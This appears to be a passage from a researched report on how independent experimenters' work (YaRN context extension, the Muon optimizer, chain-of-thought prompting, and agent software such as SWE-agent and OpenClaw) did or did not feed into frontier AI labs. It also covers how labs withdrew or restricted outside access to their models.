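YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant 1/t, where √(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1. For a fourfold extension (s = 4), the constant is about 1.3. Multiplying the scores concentrates attention on fewer tokens, which probably helps because attention is otherwise spread over more tokens in a longer text. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different values and fitting a curve to the best ones, so it is a rule of thumb. It adds no computation when the model runs, because developers can build the constant into the rotation.

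Peng and colleagues report that YaRN needs a tenth as many training tokens and 40% as many steps as earlier methods. They extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000 in 384 chip-hours, or less than $800 at around $2 an hour. Meta had used 640 chip-hours to extend the first LLaMA of that size to 16,000 tokens with position interpolation.

Extending the window this far still hurt performance. After a sixteenfold extension, the first LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, fell from 35.7% to 30.0% with YaRN and to 25.9% with position interpolation. Llama 2 lost only about two points after a 32-fold extension.

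### Who adopted it

Large companies began using the forum versions before the YaRN paper came out. Alibaba's Qwen-7B used a variant that emozilla had posted on Reddit, which adjusts the scale to the length of the current text. Meta's Code Llama raised the base to 1 million, and the YaRN paper counts this as the NTK-aware method. Meta called it "adjusted base frequency", and its engineers may have developed it independently.

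Later technical reports mention YaRN explicitly. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) describes two rounds of 1,000 training steps with YaRN, the first extending the window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and the second to 128,000. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) cites the YaRN paper for the method used to reach 131,072 tokens in the company's two open-weight models. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) call the method widely adopted, citing Qwen, and note that Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had YaRN built in during pre-training.

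The gpt-oss case is the most important for the first claim because OpenAI is a frontier lab, but gpt-oss was not its best model. On OpenAI's own tests, the larger version came close to o4-mini, a small model the company already sold. A lab that publishes weights also has a reason to choose public techniques, since the release would reveal private ones to anyone who inspected it. So the model card shows that OpenAI's engineers knew YaRN and found it good enough to ship, but not that GPT-5 or its successors use it.

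Bansal, in *LLM context window*, found in October 2026 that the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept up to about 1 million tokens, but the companies have mostly not disclosed how they achieved this. Phang and colleagues also warned that working in public gave well-funded labs ample opportunity to take ideas and publish them without attribution. The documented cases of labs using independent experimenters' ideas are therefore a minimum.

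### How much of a long window comes from YaRN

A model can accept 128,000 tokens and still use them poorly. Princeton researchers reported in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) that models whose context windows were extended with minimal training, including by position interpolation and YaRN, failed even a simple test of finding one planted fact in a long text.

Mehta and colleagues tested a harder task, in which the model must combine three facts scattered through a text of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Switching on YaRN in a finished Qwen2.5 model raised average accuracy only from 20.7% to 21.2%. Fine-tuning on short examples of the task raised it to over 80%, with or without YaRN. At the longest length, YaRN gave the fine-tuned model a modest advantage, 67% against 63%.

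Rescaling positions also doesn't reduce the computation that long texts require. In standard attention, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. OpenAI partly addressed this in gpt-oss by limiting attention in every other layer to the most recent 128 tokens, a design unrelated to YaRN. Getting from 128,000 tokens to a million probably depended more on long training data, efficient attention and a lot of memory than on the rotation formula.

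### What would have happened without the hobbyists

Without independent experimenters, position interpolation would have arrived at almost the same time, since Meta had the method ready. The NTK-aware formula and YaRN are more likely to have been real contributions, but other people were close behind. In September 2023 a second Meta team, led by Wenhan Xiong, published long-context Llama models that also used a higher base. Su, the inventor of RoPE, was working on an alternative called ReRoPE and reported that it clearly outperformed the NTK-aware method without fine-tuning, although it made the model much slower to run. Without bloc97, labs would probably have had something nearly as good within a few months.

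Closed frontier models already had longer context windows when kaiokendev's note appeared. OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic offered a 100,000-token Claude in May, a month before the note, so neither company got its methods from SuperHOT.

DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of how much compute YaRN could save a lab that adopted it. Extending the context window took about 119,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the whole training run, or 4%. If an older method had needed 2.5 times as many steps, the total would have risen by about 6%. That saving is useful to a follower lab but small next to the several-fold yearly growth in frontier training budgets. Follower labs probably benefited more from having a tested recipe that spared them the research.

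Independent experimenters gained the most, because they could now give a whole report to a model running on a home computer. Developers of llama.cpp were already building YaRN into the program when the paper appeared (cebtenzzre, 2023, in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*).

This work needed only downloadable weights and editable code, so closing every frontier lab's API would not have stopped it. An API customer could not have tried kaiokendev's idea because, as Bansal points out, the provider sets a hosted model's context window. Keeping LLaMA's weights off the internet would have hindered the work more, but not prevented it, because EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also used RoPE and were free to download. Fewer people were tinkering with those older models, so the discovery might have taken longer.

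## The Muon optimizer, from a public speed contest to frontier-scale training

Pre-training uses far more compute than extending a context window does, so an outside idea that made it more efficient could matter much more than YaRN. The best-documented candidate is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced in October 2024. Jordan, who did not work at a frontier lab, tested Muon in a public contest to train a small model quickly. By July 2025, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model.

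### A race to train a small model

A weight's gradient shows which way to adjust the weight, and the optimizer sets the size of the change. A better optimizer reaches the same error in fewer steps, which saves compute. Adam, published in 2014, and its variant AdamW have been the default choices for years.

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a training run that matched the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, made that run the starting point for a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Anyone may submit a faster program, which must run on eight H100s, leave the training and test text unchanged, and reach a loss of 3.28 on web pages not used in training. Entrants must also repeat the run often enough to rule out luck. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and a loss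 of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely options.

Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June 2024 by tuning the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and adding rotary embeddings. Muon reduced it to 24.9 minutes on 4 October, and an improved version reduced it to 22.3 a week later.

The latest record, set in October 2026, is 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the first run. A frontier lab would not want all of that speed-up. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a lookup table, built from 37 billion tokens, that lists which words tend to follow a given phrase. The table helps the model predict text that recurs across the web, such as quotations and advertisements. Better predictions of this text count fully towards the loss, but they probably do little for the model's ability to reason.

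Most of the ideas in the contest also came from elsewhere. One entry, for example, used YaRN, a published method for extending a language model's context window. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records, by 36 contributors, by where each idea came from. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the records after that.

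The effort was cheap by a large lab's standards. METR estimated the human labour behind the records at roughly $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

### What Muon does to an update

Muon works on the weight matrices inside a model. It starts with momentum, a running average of recent gradients that smooths out the differences between one batch of text and the next. Any such matrix M is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength, which mathematicians call a singular value. In symbols,

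M = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V describe the patterns and S holds the strengths. When Jordan's team looked at transformers, a few patterns usually dominated the update. Muon keeps all the patterns and makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the update is close to U Vᵀ.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write its matrix with a semicolon between the rows. Suppose the momentum is

M = [5, 4; 4, 5] = 9 × [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] + 1 × [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

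The first pattern changes how the layer responds when both inputs rise together. The second changes how it responds to a difference between them, and it is nine times weaker. Setting both strengths to 1 gives

[1, 0; 0, 1].

Adam instead divides each number in the same matrix by that number's own recent size, so if the gradients have been steady, all four numbers come out near 1. The matrix [1, 1; 1, 1] is twice the first pattern and contains none of the second, so Adam would drop the weaker pattern.

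Computing the patterns exactly at every step would be far too slow. Muon uses a shortcut called a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication and addition. It first divides M by its overall size, √(5² + 4² + 4² + 5²) ≈ 9.06, and then applies this rule five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X.

The rule leaves the patterns alone and changes each strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. In the example, the two strengths move like this:

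| Step | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The result is about [0.73, −0.02; −0.02, 0.73]. Muon multiplies this by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. Jordan deliberately chose coefficients that strengthen weak patterns as fast as possible, even though the strengths then never settle at exactly 1. He found that training went just as well with strengths anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.1.

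Nobody is sure why equalising the strengths helps. Jordan guessed that the weak patterns carry rare but useful information. Muon needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. Jordan still used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the input and output layers and for any parameters that aren't matrices.

### Where the idea came from

Very little of Muon's mathematics was new. David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with equalised gradients in 2015. In 2018 Vineet Gupta and colleagues at Google published Shampoo, an optimizer that also treats weights as matrices. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed something very like Muon in 2022, but in their best set-up it performed worse than well-tuned ordinary momentum.

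The most direct source was a 2024 paper by two academic researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. The paper showed that a stripped-down Shampoo amounts to setting all the strengths to 1, and suggested Newton-Schulz as a quick way to compute it. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft and shares the credit for the October record.

Jordan made the idea fast and showed that it worked. He applied momentum before the equalising step rather than after it, ran the iteration in low-precision arithmetic, and tuned the coefficients so that five rounds were enough. Other people in the contest improved the code, and one of them, Yuchen Jin, supplied most of the chip time. So Muon came from independent experimenters and academics working together.

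Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon*, a blog post they never turned into a formal paper, that the optimizer made the speedrun 1.35 times as fast. With Muon, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 10 hours to match the largest GPT-2 on one test, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW.

Jordan and colleagues also explained why this result should be believed when many other optimizers had beaten AdamW in a paper and then disappeared. They thought the usual reason was that researchers don't tune AdamW properly before comparing it with their own optimizer. In a contest, rivals have every reason to tune it. If AdamW could match Muon with better settings, somebody could take the record by switching back, but nobody did so in the next 12 records, which were set by seven researchers. This is a good argument for small models, but Jordan and colleagues said they did not know whether Muon would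 work above 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or whether anyone could spread it efficiently over a large cluster.

### What Moonshot had to add

Moonshot answered both questions within months. Its team included Jianlin Su, the inventor of RoPE, who explained in a post why the company chose Muon. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), the company reported that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

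Jordan's version needed two changes first. One was weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero, without which the weights grew too large over a long run. The other corrected the size of the updates. When all the strengths in a matrix with A rows and B columns equal 1, its typical entry has size

1/√max(A, B).

That is 0.71 for the two-by-two example but only 0.011 for a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, so large matrices would barely change. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 for a matrix of any shape, about the same as with AdamW. A team could then keep the learning rate it had already tuned for AdamW, which helps when each test run is expensive. PyTorch, the standard software for training models, now includes Muon and lets developers choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

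At larger scale, Muon caused a worse problem. Some attention scores grew until training became unstable. This was unlikely to show up in the speedrun, because from mid-October 2024 its model normalised the queries and keys, which keeps the scores bounded.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a safeguard to Muon and called the combination MuonClip. After each update, MuonClip checks the largest score in every attention head (one of the many parallel attention units in a layer). If that score, S, exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, both sets of weights are halved and the score drops to 100. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the technical report, explains that the clipping stopped later in training as the scores settled. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens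 without a spike in the loss.

The next table shows roughly how much the contest and K2 differ in scale. The compute figures use the common approximation of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Training run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun entry, early 2025 | 124 million | 0.73 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Moonlight | 16 billion (3 billion) | 5.7 trillion | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
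| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Training K2 took more than five million times as much computation as the speedrun entry. No volunteer could have tested Muon at that scale, and without such a test a cautious lab had little reason to risk a large training run on an optimizer described in a blog post.

Muon was also harder to run efficiently on large clusters. Jordan and colleagues had estimated that it would add 0.5% to the computation for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama. *Dion* (2025) objects that this estimate assumes no two chips repeat each other's work, and that Moonshot's implementation could not avoid such repetition. Better software seems to have solved most of the problem. NVIDIA engineers trained K2's design on 256 chips and found that each chip did 2% less of the model's own computation per second with Muon than with AdamW. *Gram Newton-Schulz*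 describes a rewritten version of Muon's iteration that cuts the optimizer's running time by up to half in trillion-parameter models.

### How much compute it saves

Moonshot's estimate that Muon nearly doubles efficiency is the most favourable, and other researchers have found much smaller gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compares AdamW with Muon and other rivals, all tuned with equal care, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon would have no advantage at 7 billion.

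The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training data. According to *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a summary of the same experiments, Muon did best at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, overtook it at eight times that ratio or more. Companies often train well past the standard ratio. K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, though it's not obvious how to apply the ratio to a model that uses only a small share of its parameters at a time.

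*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) is even more sceptical, reporting that Muon did not consistently beat Adam in controlled tests. But those tests did not use weight decay, one of the two things Moonshot had found Muon needed, so they are weaker evidence of how Muon performs as companies use it.

Evidence from larger models than Wen and colleagues tested is more favorable to Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimizers on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. It also kept improving as the batch size (the amount of text processed per step) increased, while AdamW did not. Bigger batches let a company spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, so a lab with a huge cluster may value Muon even if it saves little total compute. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026)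 argues from theory that Muon's advantage should grow with scale, especially for rare facts, and small training runs give this some support.

The projection that the gain vanishes at 7 billion parameters therefore looks too pessimistic, while a doubling at K2's size looks too optimistic, or at least unproven. Even the 30- and 72-billion-parameter tests used about a sixtieth of K2's compute. The size of the gain matters a great deal for the first claim. METR cites two estimates that better methods make training about 1.6 to 1.7 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a doubling equals almost a year and a half of progress, and a factor of 1.1 equals a little over two months. Muon alone cannot show whether small-scale gains usually survive at larger scale.

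### Who uses it, and who would have found it anyway

Other open-weight developers adopted Muon after Moonshot. According to METR, the Chinese company Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5, a 2025 model. In the United States, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites both Jordan's post and K2. In September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* described Muon as "increasingly used" for pre-training language models.

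These adopters all publish their models' weights. The first major one was Moonshot, a Chinese lab that Jordan and colleagues call a frontier lab in their list of users, though its models trailed the best American ones. OpenAI hired Jordan around the end of 2024, which suggests that it valued the work, but it is not publicly known whether its best models use Muon. It is reasonable to guess that Muon has affected the most capable models, but only its effect on labs trying to catch up is well documented.

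Frontier labs might well have developed a similar optimizer without Jordan. Shampoo came from Google, and teams at Google and Meta had both built versions for large clusters before the speedrun began. One of them could already have had an equally good optimizer in private. Still, the main ingredients had been public for years, and nobody had published a version that others wanted to use. Jordan probably brought such a version forward by months, and perhaps by longer for the open-weight companies, which could read and copy the code.

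Jordan needed rented chips, public data and other people's papers. None of the work depended on a frontier lab's API, so a ban on outside access to GPT-4 would not have affected Muon's development.

That may be less true of the speedrun now, because AI agents have started to compete in it. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, found that agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but depended on human records for new ideas. It later tested 18 models on a version of the contest devoted to optimizers, and published the results in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record. An entrant who can't use Fable 5 is at a disadvantage, but can still make progress with Kimi K3, which anyone can download. It closed 52% of the gap, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.

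## Reasoning prompts and software agents built on rented models

YaRN and Muon came from people who could modify the models they worked with. Other experimenters had only rented access to someone else's model, so they worked on prompts and the software around it. Their record is the best evidence on whether closing frontier APIs would also slow the labs.

### What players of a text game found in GPT-3

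AI Dungeon is an adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to what the player types. In July 2020 its maker, Latitude, gave paying players a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's new model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had a waiting list for its own API, so for many people the game was the quickest way to try GPT-3.

GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that players and early API users found a workaround within weeks. If they wrote a scene in which a character worked through a sum one step at a time, GPT-3 could often solve problems it otherwise got wrong.

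Posts from the time support this account. Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, used AI Dungeon to lead GPT-3 through adding a list of numbers. One copy of the model extracted the next number and another kept the running total. The model struggled with larger additions, and Robertson almost quit several times while looking for prompts that worked. A reader who pasted the same opening question got a useless answer. Robertson also called the idea unoriginal.

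In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described the trick in a paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They wrote that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's API had mostly shared such methods on blogs and social media, and they credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. In those experiments a person had to guide the model through the dialogue. Reynolds and McDonell instead tried a fixed line, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and printed a few examples of the results, but didn't measure how often it worked. Their only scored test was on French-to-English translation, because they were short of time and money. OpenAI had given them access to GPT-3.

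The reports about AI Dungeon are correct, although its players share the credit with API users and the underlying idea was older. Researchers trained a model to write out its working in 2017, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-3 in 2021. The players discovered that GPT-3 could already do this to some extent without extra training.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that answers immediately has to choose the first token of its answer in one pass through its layers. If it writes out intermediate results first, it can build on them, much as a person uses scratch paper.

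Gwern offers a simple model of the benefit. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is

P = pⁿ.

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of five independent steps right, it has a 59% chance of getting all five right. At 99% per step, that chance is 95%. Splitting a problem into easier steps raises the chance of getting each one right, and even a small rise compounds over the whole problem.

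*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) tested whether the content of the reasoning steps matters or just the extra computation. When models printed a row of dots instead of the steps, they had extra tokens to compute with but no reasoning to read back, and they did about as well as when they answered directly. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either.

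### Google's own models and Tokyo's rented one

Wei and colleagues put eight problems with worked solutions before each new question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The team also ran OpenAI's GPT-3 and its code-writing model, Codex, though people often describe the team as having relied on in-house models.

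The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly, so nobody could have found the effect on a small model at home. BLOOM, a downloadable model of roughly GPT-3's size, did not appear until July 2022, two years after the AI Dungeon experiments.

Four months after Google's paper came out, a mostly Tokyo-based team with a Google co-author showed that the solved examples were not essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, then fed the model's reasoning back in with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. They ran the GPT-3 experiments through OpenAI's API, mostly in April and May 2022. The table gives some of the scores for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained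 to follow instructions.

| Test | Direct answer | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Formatting explains part of some of these gaps. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the coin answer in different words, the direct score rose to 53.8%, about what guessing would give. The arithmetic gains barely changed under the same test. Prompts with eight solved examples still scored higher than the single sentence, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

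This was useful work by a university group, and its tests on GPT-3 depended on a rented model. But Google had already published the larger finding, and the team got similar gains in tests on PaLM, which Google had not released.

It is harder to say whether Google learned anything from the AI Dungeon players. A later version of Wei and colleagues' paper cites Reynolds and McDonell, but for the separate point that results vary with the choice of examples. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that only a small group knew the trick for a few years and that labs made rapid gains once it became public. Others replied that people at the labs had discussed it many times, and that it became widely used when models were good enough to use it.

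The sceptics probably have the better case. Google's paper came about 18 months after the first posts, and OpenAI had been training GPT-3 on written-out solutions in the meantime. The players were first to show what prompting alone could do, but they probably didn't bring Google's result forward by much.

### Training replaces the prompt

Users no longer need to tell a leading model to think in steps. Gwern notes that by 2023 developers commonly trained models on step-by-step text that other models had written. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to improve the steps in o1, released in September 2024.

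In this kind of training, a program checks the model's final answers to math and programming problems, and the optimizer makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Andrej Karpathy described this as a major new stage of training in his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes. Models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone writing out the strategy.

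Reasoning models now produce results far beyond anything a prompt could have got out of GPT-3. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. An AI Dungeon player could show that GPT-3 did better when it worked in steps, but had no way to retrain the model to take better steps.

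### OpenAI switches off Codex

A lab can withdraw a rented model abruptly, as OpenAI did with Codex in March 2023. OpenAI had offered Codex through its API since August 2021, in what it called a private beta (OpenAI, 2021). According to Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, people also used Codex for tasks that had little to do with programming, partly because it was free.

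On a Monday, OpenAI announced that it would end access to Codex that Thursday, 23 March. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two Princeton researchers, found 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Anyone checking those results needed the same model, because a different result on a newer one could come from the change of model or from a mistake in the original paper.

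OpenAI told users to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo and said it gave better programming results. AI Snake Oil objected that GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse than Codex in some settings and could not reproduce the old Codex experiments in any case. In The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, a developer complained that building on OpenAI now looked risky.

In a Twitter thread started by jkronand (2023), one user warned that research outside the big industry labs would become exceedingly difficult if those labs kept withdrawing models. Another had no sympathy and thought academics should have used open-source tools. That was good advice in principle, but in early 2023 the open alternatives were much weaker. AI Snake Oil suggested BLOOM, which anyone could keep a copy of, but it was a poor substitute for Codex at writing code.

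Within days, OpenAI partly backed down and let researchers, but not other developers, apply through a form to keep using Codex. The Decoder quotes its explanation on Twitter: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". AI Snake Oil pointed out that OpenAI had not said who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how long the access would last.

The episode shows fairly clearly that withdrawing a model can disrupt outside research, but it gives no sign that the frontier slowed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better model than Codex, nine days before the cut-off. This was a mild test, because outsiders lost an ageing model and could move to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whereas the June 2026 withdrawal affected Anthropic's most advanced models.

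Routine model retirements do similar damage but attract less attention. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment behind Kojima and colleagues' best-known scores.

### How an agent works, and why Auto-GPT mostly didn't

An agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out its instructions. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program:

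1. The software sends the model the request, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with one action, such as opening a file.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. It sends the longer record back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

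Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 wrote its own list of tasks, searched the web and saved files. Within weeks, more than 100,000 users had starred (bookmarked) the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Auto-GPT attracted a lot of attention, but it was poor at finishing tasks. It often repeated itself, lost track of the goal or kept running up charges without making progress. Compounding errors may explain this. By Gwern's formula, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time. The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that detects and fixes its own mistakes, but GPT-4 did not do that reliably either.

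Richards also wasn't the first to build such a loop. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web with text commands. In October 2022 researchers from Princeton and Google described ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. A week before Auto-GPT appeared, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. Labs already knew that models could use tools, but Auto-GPT's popularity publicly showed them how many people wanted an assistant that would work unattended.

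### What Princeton's SWE-agent added

SWE-agent, from Princeton in 2024, is a stronger example of outsiders improving how agents work. It grew out of SWE-bench, a test made by much of the same team. The test contains 2,294 real problems from software projects and automatically checks whether the agent's fix works.

The team thought that models, like human programmers, need tools designed for them. SWE-agent showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the software rejected it and showed the model the error. Searches returned short lists so that the results wouldn't take up too much of the record.

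With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier approach that did not use a loop. On a smaller set of 300 problems, the same model solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's special tools. Showing the model whole files lowered the 18% to about 13%, and removing the check on edits lowered it to 15%.

An improvement from 11% to 18% without changing the model is impressive. It required API access, because no downloadable model in early 2024 was as good at this work as GPT-4 Turbo. But the researchers were academics, so SWE-agent is stronger evidence for the value of outside research than for the value of hobbyists' work.

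In 2025 the same group weakened the case for its own design by releasing mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give the model a command line and almost nothing else. The group tested many models with it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI and the Princeton researchers had checked for fairness. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved about 22%, while Claude Opus 4, from 2025, solved about 68%. The software around the model was the same, so the difference came from the models. Some of the fixes may have been in the newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores, but this seems unlikely to explain a threefold increase.

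Good tools therefore helped a weak model a lot, and labs then trained models that needed much less help. Labs adopted the Princeton group's test, and for about two years regularly quoted scores on it when they released models. The test may have influenced frontier models more than SWE-agent's tools did. It gave rival labs a common target, and a set of software problems with automatic checks is also the kind of material that reinforcement learning needs.

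Labs had meanwhile begun selling their own agents. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a command line, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with two agents in April and May, reusing the name Codex for both.

### OpenClaw and the limits of 2026

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read email, run programs and start itself on a schedule to check for tasks. Whichever model the user connects does the reasoning, and Steinberger at first recommended Claude. The project was originally called Clawdbot, until Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude. Use of the agent spread very quickly in January 2026.

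Steinberger fits the definition of an independent experimenter, although he had already built a successful software company and could afford to spend months on a side project. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and OpenClaw moved to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support.

This is a very direct transfer from an independent experimenter to a frontier lab. OpenAI gained Steinberger's ideas about products and his experience running an agent that many people used every day. OpenClaw's code was already free to copy and didn't contain a new way to train models. Steinberger had written much of it with the help of OpenAI's own coding agent.

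Anthropic did not hire him, but in March 2026 it began letting users message Claude Code from Telegram and Discord, as OpenClaw's users could already do with their agents.

Labs were also restricting outside agents by then. In January, Anthropic blocked tools such as OpenCode, a rival to Claude Code, from using a customer's Claude subscription. In February, Google suspended some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to their accounts. Anthropic made the largest change in April, when it moved outside agents to metered payment. But OpenAI let people use its subscriptions in some outside tools.

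The agent loop explains why cost was a real problem, because the software sends the whole record back at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-step task makes the model read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

At $5 per million tokens, the task costs about $50. Providers usually charge much less for text the model has just read, often around a tenth of the price, which lowers the cost to roughly $5. An agent that runs several such tasks a day would still cost far more than a $20 monthly subscription brings in.

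Anthropic said its subscriptions weren't designed for this kind of use. Steinberger, who by then worked for a competitor, accused it of copying popular features and then locking out open source. Both claims could be true. Claude Code could also use a lot of tokens but stayed in the subscription, so the change favoured Anthropic's own product over OpenClaw even if the costs were real.

Developers willing to pay the API price could keep using Claude, and others could connect OpenClaw to another company's model. The burden fell mostly on hobbyists, because they had relied on a fixed monthly bill. It's hard to see how this slowed Anthropic or OpenAI, and it may even have freed chips for their other work.

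### Could open-weight models do the job now?

An experimenter who lost every closed API today would be much better off than an AI Dungeon player in 2020. In mid-2025, Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3-Coder already solved about 55% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, against 22% for GPT-4o, the kind of model the Princeton team had rented a year earlier. An experimenter can probably test a new file viewer, a better way to store an agent's notes or a method for splitting up tasks on an open-weight model.

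Open weights also deal with what went wrong with Codex, because a researcher who keeps a copy can rerun an experiment years later.

The best open models are too big to run on most home computers. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, needs about 408 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, so most experimenters would have to rent it. Renting an open model is safer than depending on one lab because several companies can host the same model, but it still costs money.

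A lag of some months matters more for the most demanding tasks. If an open model fails halfway through a long job, an experimenter can't tell whether a new design is bad or would work with a stronger model. Lessons from a weaker model can also go out of date, as most of SWE-agent's special tools did.

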